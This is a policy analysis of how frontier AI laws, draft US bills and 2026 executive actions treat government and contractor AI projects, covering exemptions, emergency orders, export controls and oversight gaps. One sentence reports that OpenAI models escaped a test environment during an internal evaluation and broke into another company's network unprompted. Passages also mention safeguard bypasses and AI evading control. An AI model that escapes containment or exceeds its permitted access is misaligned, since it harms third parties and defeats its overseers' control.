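Few other countries have binding duties that a government AI project would need an exemption from. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found were in binding law, and none of the jurisdictions outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models.

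The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence from the treaty. It also does not require states to apply the treaty to activities related to protecting their national security interests, on the understanding that they still respect international law and their own democratic institutions.

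The treaty's "related to" is much looser than the EU's "exclusively for". A system that served both an intelligence service and a police force could qualify, at least for the intelligence work, and each state would be the first to judge its own interests. Unlike the EU's clause, the treaty includes a reminder of other obligations. Its explanatory report refers to the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no exclusion for national security, as Verfassungsblog points out. A state could therefore still be taken to court for violating someone's rights with an exempt system, though this would do little to restrain a secret training run that had not yet affected anyone.

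South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, excludes AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree. "Solely" resembles the EU's "exclusively", but the Korean clause covers development and refers to AI in general, so it avoids the EU Act's uncertainty about models. The government must define the exempt category in a legal instrument, but the executive still decides how far its own exemption reaches.

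Canada considered a test based on control. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended, would have excluded any product, service or activity under the direction or control of the defence minister or the heads of two intelligence agencies. The government could have added other departments by regulation. Training a model to the defence ministry's instructions would probably have been excluded, even if a company did the work and whatever else the model could do. The law would have applied if the company had later sold the model on its own account, because the ministry would no longer have been in control.

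## What United States frontier AI bills and state laws say about government projects

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July 2026, contains no general exemption for defence or intelligence work. Government projects may still fall outside it because its definitions describe businesses. A developer must operate in interstate or foreign commerce, and most duties apply only to developers with large revenues. A federal laboratory that trained a frontier model for intelligence agencies would probably avoid nearly all of these duties, but a company that trained the same model under contract probably would not.

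### What the FRONTIER Act would require

In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan published a draft of a broad AI law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill puts developers into three groups. Its financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include the developer's affiliates.

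| Group | Test | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | Operates in interstate or foreign commerce and has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report when releasing a model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; file a disclosure statement; send the Commerce Department regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
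| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Accept continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

Under the bill, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and officials have no power to refuse permission, so the requirement does not amount to a licence. The fine for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day, or about $3.65 million a year, which is under 0.4% of the $1 billion a developer must have spent to come under the rule. The Commerce Department would license the organisations that assess very large developers, but not the models.

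The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. This could leave gaps as algorithms improve, and Anthropic has already reported that most of the models it released in 2026 were below the threshold.

### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve the model helping someone develop or release a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful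 human oversight, or evading control.

An emergency order would go through these stages:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence for the order.
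3. The Secretary can then issue a final order for 90 days, and can renew it any number of times. Each renewal needs a new written finding based on the facts at that time.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Until there is a final order, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

An order also covers altered versions of the model and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, later models that the developer trains largely on the original model's outputs. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and deliberate violations carry up to ten years in prison.

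The Secretary could therefore hold a company at its current level for years, but would have to find every 90 days that the danger was still imminent. That makes emergency orders a poor tool for a general slowdown, which would need separate findings about each developer's models.

The Secretary could also limit an order to "particular persons or categories of persons" or to particular uses. For example, an order could stop a company from selling a model to the public but let it keep supplying the National Security Agency (NSA). This would work much like a waiver for government work, although the bill contains no separate waiver procedure.

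Another clause makes emergency orders the only way any federal official, including the president, may restrict a frontier developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not use a different law for that purpose unless it expressly referred to this section, and a developer could sue to block an attempt. Officials could still act on other grounds, for example by refusing to buy a company's products or by restricting its exports because they might help a foreign army. Whether the clause applied would depend largely on the reason an official gave, so a government that wanted to avoid it would have an incentive to describe a safety problem as something else.

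### Risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government"

The definition of catastrophic risk excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government", as did the definition in the June draft. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already had similar wording, and Obernolte and Trahan may have taken theirs from it.

The exclusion can be read narrowly or broadly. On a narrow reading, it covers what the government does with a model. If the NSA used a company's model in a lawful cyberattack on a foreign power station, the company would not have to treat the damage as a catastrophic risk of its product. Without the exclusion, companies that sell AI for military use might have to count the intended effects of weapons as safety failures.

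On the broad reading, training a model is itself an activity, so a federal agency that lawfully trains one creates no catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, even if the model might escape. The Secretary of Commerce could then never issue an emergency order against the agency, because such an order requires an imminent catastrophic risk.

The narrow reading seems better, since a model's escape is not really something the government does. But the definition begins with risks from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, and if the developer is a federal agency, each of these is arguably a federal activity.

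Some incident reporting would remain even under the broad reading. The FRONTIER Act treats the theft of a model's parameters and the loss of control over a model as critical safety incidents, whether or not they involve a catastrophic risk. A federal agency would have to report them within 72 hours if it counted as a frontier developer.

### A national laboratory that trains a model for intelligence agencies

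Suppose a national laboratory trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^26 operations and spends $8 billion on it within three years. The laboratory sells nothing, and only intelligence agencies use the model. Then suppose a company does the same work on its own computers, under contract with those agencies.

| Definition | Laboratory | Company under contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier model | Unclear. The computation is five times the threshold, but the model may not be in commerce | Probably yes |
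| Frontier developer | Unclear, for the same reason | Yes, if the model qualifies |
| Large frontier developer | Probably not, because it has no sales | Yes, if it earns more than $50 million |
| Very large frontier developer | No, because it spent less than $10 billion | Only if its revenue exceeds $5 billion and it and its affiliates spent another $2 billion on AI |
| Deploys the model | Unclear, because another federal agency may not be a "third party" | Yes |
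| Catastrophic risk | Possibly none, on the broad reading | Yes, except from the agencies' own lawful activity |

Whether the laboratory is covered depends first on what counts as commerce. A frontier model must be "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". If "in interstate or foreign commerce" applies only to "used", the laboratory's model qualifies as soon as anyone else gets access to it. If the phrase also applies to "made available", which is the more natural reading, the access itself must be part of commerce. Even if the laboratory sent results from New Mexico to analysts in Virginia, one part of the government would be helping another without payment, which doesn't look much like commerce.

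The laboratory itself must also operate in commerce. It would buy chips and electricity from companies in other states, which could be enough. But in *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001), the Supreme Court read "in commerce" more narrowly than "affecting commerce", the phrase Congress uses when it wants a law to reach as far as the Constitution allows. A court could decide that a laboratory that buys from other states but sells nothing does not operate in commerce.

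The developer must also be an "entity", a term the FRONTIER Act does not define. The word can include a public body, and the Act's section on state laws refers to an "agency, regulator, or other governmental entity". But the sponsors seem to have had companies in mind. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focused on a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

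The exclusive-means clause is further evidence that the sponsors weren't thinking of federal laboratories. If a laboratory were a frontier developer, only the Secretary of Commerce, not the president, could order it to stop a dangerous training run on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, even though the laboratory belongs to the Energy Department. Congress could hardly have intended this, and it might be unconstitutional. Notice of emergency orders would go to committees that deal with commerce, energy and the courts, but not to the armed services and intelligence committees, which oversee most secret projects.

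If the laboratory counted as a frontier developer, it would probably not be a large one. Its $8 billion of spending is well above the threshold, but it has no revenue in the ordinary sense. The intelligence agencies might reimburse its costs, and an accountant could perhaps count those payments as revenue, because the bill does not define "gross revenues." Affiliates' revenue could also count, so if the rest of the federal government were under common control with the laboratory, federal sales of stamps and electricity would be included, which would be absurd.

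The laboratory's two main duties would then be to report serious incidents and to produce a report when it deployed the model. The second duty applies only if the intelligence agencies are third parties. If they are, the laboratory could delay publishing the report, because the FRONTIER Act allows this for deployments that are confidential "for reasons of security or national security". It would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time of the deployment, but would have to publish it only if it later deployed the model without such secrecy, which might never happen if the model stayed inside the intelligence agencies.

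The June draft would have exempted the laboratory fairly clearly, because it did not count an organisation with less than $50 million in yearly revenue as a frontier developer. The July bill moved the revenue test to the second group and added the commerce requirement to the first, which made the laboratory's exemption uncertain.

Enforcement would be difficult in any case. The Attorney General would have to sue another part of the executive branch, and a state could not collect a fine from the federal government without clear consent from Congress, which the bill does not give. Ohio was denied fines for lack of such consent in the 1992 case about the Fernald uranium plant.

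The example also assumes that the laboratory is part of the government, but private companies or universities run nearly all the Energy Department's national laboratories under contract. If a court decided that the operator had trained the model, the laboratory would be in almost the same position as a contractor.

### A company that does the same work under contract

The company sells a service to customers in other states, so it operates in interstate commerce, and its model very likely does too. Its revenue would be at least $50 million, since no company would do $8 billion of work for less. The company is therefore probably a large frontier developer, unless the government bought the computers itself, in which case the company might not have "paid or incurred" the first billion dollars of AI spending.

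A specialist contractor that spent only the $8 billion would stay in the second group. An established AI company would probably reach the third, because it would also have spent billions on commercial models. Whether a licensed organisation assesses a secret model could therefore depend on which contractor builds it, even if the model and the contract are the same.

The bill's definition of an affiliate may let a company change this result. It covers organisations that control each other "through an intermediary" but does not mention direct control, so on a literal reading, a subsidiary that the parent company owns directly is not an affiliate. A company could set up such a subsidiary for government work, and the parent's revenue and spending would not count towards the subsidiary's totals. The omission looks like a drafting mistake, and a court might well correct it.

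The company's training run is probably not an "activity of the Federal Government". Unlike the 1954 nuclear exemption for contractors, that phrase does not mention work *for* the government. An auditor would therefore consider whether someone could steal the company's model or whether it might escape, but could ignore the harm an intelligence agency might lawfully do with it.

Secrecy is a bigger problem than the definitions. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to give their yearly auditor access to all the records, systems and staff it reasonably needs, but lets them impose security rules to protect national security, such as reviewing documents only on site. For the licensed organisations that assess very large developers, the bill allows such rules only to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. It also has no procedure for giving these assessors security clearances.

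One law could therefore require a very large contractor to open its files to an assessor, while another made it a crime to disclose the classified ones. In practice the company would withhold the classified material, and the assessor would have to record the limitation in its report. The assessment could be least complete for the models that matter most to national security.

The contractor would report the model to the Commerce Department on the same terms as the laboratory, so an official outside the intelligence agencies would at least know that the model existed. The contractor could deliver the model before that official read the report. It might not have to send a report at all if it gave the agencies the model mainly to develop or evaluate it, because the bill does not count that as deployment. An agency could run a long "evaluation" while its analysts became familiar with the model.

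### Three Senate bills

Bills introduced in the Senate would give the government more power over the release of a model, or earlier access to it. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), and Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. Both followed Mitt Romney's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*.

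| Bill | Main legal effect | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Filing, reports and audits, with emergency power to stop a model | Introduced July 23, 2026; before two House committees in early September |
| S. 2938 | Compulsory government testing, and no release for developers that refuse it | Introduced September 29, 2025; no action after referral to committee as of June 2026 |
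| Warner's bill | Access for the NSA 21 days before release | Published in July 2026, without a bill number |
| Romney's bill | Review before release, with power to refuse | Introduced December 19, 2024; lapsed in January 2025 |

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, three from each party. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Legisletter's *S. 2938* shows two cosponsors for the Hawley and Blumenthal bill and no Senate floor debate. Any of these 2025 and 2026 bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

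Romney's bill was the closest to a licence, because the Commerce Department could have prohibited a model's deployment after a review. It might also have covered the laboratory in the example. The bill covered a model if it was "accessible to users in the United States", as a model used daily by analysts in Virginia would be. It had no revenue test and didn't require the model to be in commerce. Handing the model to another agency could have counted as deployment, because it would have left the developer's custody.

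Romney's bill used the word "person" for developers and defined it as "an individual or entity", which leaves unclear whether federal agencies are covered. The Supreme Court presumes that "person" does not include a federal agency. In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Court held that a federal agency was not a "person" entitled to challenge a patent through certain procedures, because Congress had not made that clear. An AI bill could settle the question by naming government agencies in its definition, as the 1954 Atomic Energy Act did. That definition is why the Tennessee Valley Authority needs reactor licences.

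Romney's bill also required the review office to work with the NSA, the Energy Department and the agency that runs the nuclear weapons programme, each of which had to lend it at least one employee for a year or more. This would have given the office people with the security clearances to examine a secret model, but some of them would have come from agencies with an interest in its decisions, because those agencies might want to build or use such a model.

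### Hawley and Blumenthal's bill and the Energy Department

S. 2938 would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department testing programme. They would have to hand over the model's code, training data and parameters on request. A developer that did not comply could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation.

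This is less than a licence, because a developer that takes part may release its model even if it does badly in the tests. The Energy Department would write a report on the risks and recommend precautions. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post by a specialist in security regulation, argues that the bill is still a "de facto regulatory scheme" that would certainly turn into active regulation. The bill gives some support to this prediction, since it would require the department to send Congress, within 360 days, a plan for permanent oversight that includes recommended "licensing requirements".

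The laboratory in the example would probably not have to take part, because the bill covers only systems meant for commerce and does not define the "person" who must comply. The Energy Department would therefore test companies' models without any clear duty to test its own.

The department also builds AI. Its Genesis Mission, which began in November 2025, is meant to train scientific models on federal data using the national laboratories' computers. The department would therefore both develop and evaluate AI, a conflict like the one inside the old Atomic Energy Commission. Its evaluators could be too lenient with the department's own laboratories, or too strict with a company that competed with them for staff and chips.

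The department would also receive the private companies' most valuable secrets. S. 2938 limits its requests to material "necessary to carry out the program", but doesn't bar the department from later using that material in its own models. If Congress capped companies at a certain level, an exempt Energy Department project that already had their code and parameters could be barely behind them. A short clause could forbid such reuse, although outsiders would struggle to check whether a secret project complied.

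Under the bill, the Energy Department could only propose nationalization, and Congress would have to pass another law to carry it out. The testing programme must develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that escape human control.

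If Congress nationalized a project, it would have to decide which rules applied afterwards. The project might no longer develop its model "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", so it could leave the testing programme just when it became most dangerous. The Energy Department would also recommend whether the government should take over an industry in which the department had its own projects. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

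### Warner's bill and the NSA

Warner's bill defines a frontier model as one that performs well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A new board of officials and outside experts would develop tests for these capabilities. The definition is vaguer than a compute threshold, but it would also cover dangerous models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

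The provider of such a model would have to give the NSA's AI security centre access to it, including the parameters and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before introducing the model into interstate or foreign commerce. The provider would also have to register the model. The NSA could test it and offer guidance, but could not refuse permission.

The wording of the penalty makes this less certain. A provider that failed to give access would pay at least $100,000 for each day its model was on the market without having "obtained the voluntary security guidance" from the NSA. The fine depends partly on whether the provider has obtained guidance that the bill calls voluntary. Before facing a lawsuit, the provider would have seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access, so the clause would probably have little effect on a provider that cooperated.

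These duties begin when a model enters commerce, so a company could train one and use it internally for years without telling the NSA. A federal laboratory that served only other agencies could probably do the same. A contractor that sold a model to any agency, even the Army, would be introducing it into commerce and would have to give the NSA access. If the NSA itself had ordered the work, it would be both the customer and the tester.

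The NSA would also have mixed motives regarding commercial models, because it both protects American computer networks and breaks into foreign ones, and a model that is good at finding software flaws helps with both. Under Warner's bill, other federal agencies could use the NSA's test facility if they paid their share of the costs. The agencies could therefore try each new commercial model before its public release, and the public would learn nothing about the agencies' own systems.

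### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish a report when they release one and to tell the state about serious incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The legislature's first version would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, and they dropped the ban. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law. None of these states requires developers to get approval before training a model.

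The wording of these laws matters little for federal projects, because the Constitution stops states from regulating federal operations unless Congress clearly allows it. In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), a case about a uranium plant in Ohio, the Supreme Court said this protection also covers federally owned facilities that private contractors run. California therefore almost certainly could not apply SB 53 to a model trained at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, even though the lab is in California and a private company employs its staff.

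A contractor that works in its own data centre has less protection from state law, because a state may usually apply a general law to it, provided the law does not single out federal contractors or obstruct federal work. However, SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer.

This clause lets a federal agency create a partial exemption by contract. If the contract forbids the company from disclosing that a model exists, the company cannot publish a report on it, and the state's duty to do so no longer applies. The agency doesn't need to ask California or prove that the secrecy is necessary. Duties that don't conflict with the contract would remain, so the company would still have to follow its safety framework for its other models. This clause is the closest of the American frontier AI rules to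 the nuclear exemption for contractors, although it removes only reporting and safety duties.

The FRONTIER Act would override much of this by stopping states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency, outside audits or incident reports. "New" could mean any duty beyond the federal ones, or only those that states create after the Act passes, in which case SB 53 might survive. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the override in the July bill has no end date.

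The ban on state rules also covers more developers than the federal duties do. It protects any organisation that builds or owns an AI model "for internal use or for use by a third party", with no threshold for computation, revenue or spending. If a contractor spent less than the federal threshold, for example because the government had supplied its computers, federal law would not require it to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, and California could not require it to either.

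## Government access to frontier models during the 2026 United States restrictions

In June 2026 the executive branch stopped the sale of two of the strongest American models, without waiting for Congress to pass any of these bills. It lifted the restrictions in stages, and government agencies were among the first to regain access to one of the models. Also in June, President Trump ordered defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster. The restrictions limited who could use finished models but did not forbid any company from training new ones.

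### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, two months after Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. Most of the order, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with defending computer networks. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of hacking ability and a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. The framework was to work like this:

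1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials and using the classified benchmark.
2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

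Under the order, the 30-day period ends when the trusted partners get the model, so the public could wait longer. Press reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release, including *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The order also provides for limits on how the government uses a model during the preview, but leaves the specific limits to the framework. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get covered models "where appropriate". The government could therefore get early access to a model to review it and use the model later.

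The test measures only one kind of capability, unlike the compute thresholds in most of the bills, so it could miss a model that was poor at hacking but helpful to someone making a biological weapon. The order also relies on the NSA, which would have the same conflict of interest as it would under Senator Warner's bill.

Tech Policy Press reported that, before the order, some officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs. The final text instead states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That sentence limits only section 3, so officials kept their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

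### The letters of June 12, 26 and 30

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards against hacking. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the first of three decisions.

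| Date | Decision | Effect on access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 12 | Anthropic needs a licence to give any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5 | Anthropic switches both models off for all customers |
| June 26 | No licence needed for Mythos 5 for listed partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own | More than 100 American institutions can use Mythos 5; Fable 5 stays off |
| June 30 | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models | Anthropic can restore general access |

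Lutnick wrote on June 12 that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He acted after Amazon warned that people could bypass the models' safeguards. The administration said Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic replied that the bypass had uncovered only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported the company in an open letter on June 14.

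The letter took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours, even though the letter did not order it to cut off Americans. Five senators described these events in an August letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026).

The June 26 letter was a case-by-case waiver. It exempted the organisations named in an annex, which included major companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not explain what this involved. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he withdrew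 the controls four days later, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

American agencies did not need a licence under these letters, because the letters concerned foreign nationals. Agencies that relied on Anthropic's ordinary service presumably still lost access for two weeks. For the next four days, the listed agencies and companies could use Mythos 5 while other customers had neither model. The agencies therefore had brief priority over other customers, but no model more advanced than those Anthropic had already built.

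### Whether export law covers access to a model

The first letter relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. An existing regulation lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

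Both grounds are open to challenge. Customers normally use a model like Fable 5 over the internet and never receive a copy. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought it lacked this authority. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for using the military intelligence rule, which is tied to specific countries, to cover every foreigner.

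One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Lutnick withdrew the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, which may have made the case moot. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). A single department could therefore take a leading model off the market by letter, without issuing a public rule or getting another agency's agreement.

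Domestic government work also falls outside export law, so it needs no exemption. Export law applies when technology goes abroad or to a foreign national. Neither happens when an American agency trains a model with American staff and keeps it in the United States.

### Whether the framework is a licence in practice

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline, but that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. On August 4, officials discussed the framework privately with more than ten companies and told them it would not apply for now to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. This is an odd gap for a security review, because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copied it.

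The document was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, when Conner wrote about it. A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for it to be published. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that only the big companies had read the rules, so they could prepare for a review that smaller competitors knew little about.

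Conner had already made the fullest case that the framework amounts to licensing, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the government sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets it early, has influenced when the public gets it, and has shown that it can take a model away. A company that receives a "voluntary" request after June 12 therefore knows what may follow if it refuses.

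On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who they were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described the arrangement to Yicai as soft compliance, because a company could hardly refuse once the White House saw a national security risk.

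The administration responds that the framework is voluntary under the order's own terms. The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines a review, and the June 12 letter was based on a separate law and a specific complaint about a jailbreak. Benno Kass, a Commerce Department spokesman, also defended the department's speed, saying it had worked "in just two weeks" to protect both American leadership in AI and national security.

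Conner's description fits the events of June and July better than the administration's does, because two leading companies held back finished models until officials were satisfied. It is harder to say whether Conner's description still fits, because the rules are secret and the Commerce Department has not published a case of a company refusing.

The arrangement also lacks most of what makes a licence predictable. The senators asked which standards and legal powers the administration was using, which officials decided, and how a company could respond with evidence or appeal. A normal licensing law sets these out in its text. Conner concedes that blocking Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with disclosure and court review. He worries that a president could use the present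 system for favours, for example by giving one political party's committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the other's.

### Effects on training and internal use

The June restrictions caused only a slight slowdown. They stopped Anthropic from selling its best models for 18 days and delayed OpenAI's general release of GPT-5.6 by about 12 days. Neither company had to stop a training run or delete a model. With one exception, each could keep using its own models to help build the next ones.

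That exception concerned Anthropic's foreign employees. From June 12 to June 26, the company needed a licence to give them access to Mythos 5, even if they worked in the United States. AI companies employ many researchers from abroad, so the requirement may have delayed some internal work for two weeks. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading, the department's reasoning could also apply to foreign employees who develop or maintain a company's AI infrastructure. Export controls would then restrict who could do development work, but a company could in principle continue with American staff alone.

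The voluntary framework leaves much the same gap for internal use as Romney's bill, because it ties the timing of the government's access to a model's planned release. In July, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into another company's network without instructions to do so.

These events provide little evidence about what an exempt project would do if companies had to stop training, because agencies were waiting for the same commercial models as everyone else. They do show that the government can restrict foreigners' or the public's access to a model and still arrange access for itself, and a second presidential document made government access a priority.

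### Memorandum 11

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, three days after the executive order. It applies to the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies, and other bodies with a national security role. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs them to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to their staff "without delay".

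The two documents are compatible, but the order allows slower public release while the memorandum calls for faster government adoption. Under the order, a developer that cooperates may withhold a model from other users for up to 30 days. The memorandum gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so they could quickly adopt new models from several suppliers. The aim was to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff. A delay in public release also narrows that gap, even if the agencies do nothing.

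The memorandum mostly assumes that agencies will buy or adapt commercial and open-source models. Where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, they may "develop AI technologies internally", but must share the results across the national security agencies where possible. Officials also had 90 days to plan for more computing power, including high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". These provisions permit and prepare for an exempt project, but they do not set one up, name a model to train or provide money, which would have to come from Congress.

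The same document replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that this removed some restrictions. In their place the White House ordered a set of internal checks:

- By September 3, the Defense Department was to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and must then review it every year.
- By the same date, the committee that sets security policy for national security computer systems and the White House budget office were to issue rules for governing AI in those systems, with reporting requirements. The rules should resemble the civilian ones "to the extent appropriate".
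- By October 3, defence and intelligence officials were to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with minimum security practices.
- By October 3, they were also to submit standard methods for testing AI systems to two White House officials.
- Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for protecting civil liberties, and must review their AI policies every year.

These checks partly overlap with the requirements of a licence, especially in their testing methods. A general-purpose model that an agency trained for itself would at least need to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", in the memorandum's words. But the officials who write the tests run or serve the programmes being tested, and their reviewers also work for the president. Nobody outside that chain of command has to approve a training run. Under the memorandum's last section, no one can enforce it in court.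 That clause is standard in such documents, but it matters more when the rules have no basis in statute.

The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the limits, or exceptions to them, may be secret. EPIC, a privacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law while telling agencies to speed up. Under this arrangement, agencies regulate themselves on safety from accidents or loss of control, as the Atomic Energy Commission did at its weapons plants.

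### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A supplier could in theory write limits into its contract, which would provide the outside check that the memorandum lacks. Anthropic tried this early in 2026, when it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department rejected the restrictions and designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that lets officials exclude a supplier from government work.

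Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with different results. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), reports that a federal court in California found in August that one of them was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

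The California ruling protects a company from punishment for what it says, but it doesn't oblige the government to buy on the company's terms. A department that dislikes one supplier's limits can go to another. Conner notes that OpenAI signed its own contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic. The appeals ruling weakens suppliers' position further, because they usually enforce limits on a model by keeping some technical influence over it. If that influence is itself a reason to exclude a supplier, a company can set safety terms but may lose the contract for being able to enforce them.

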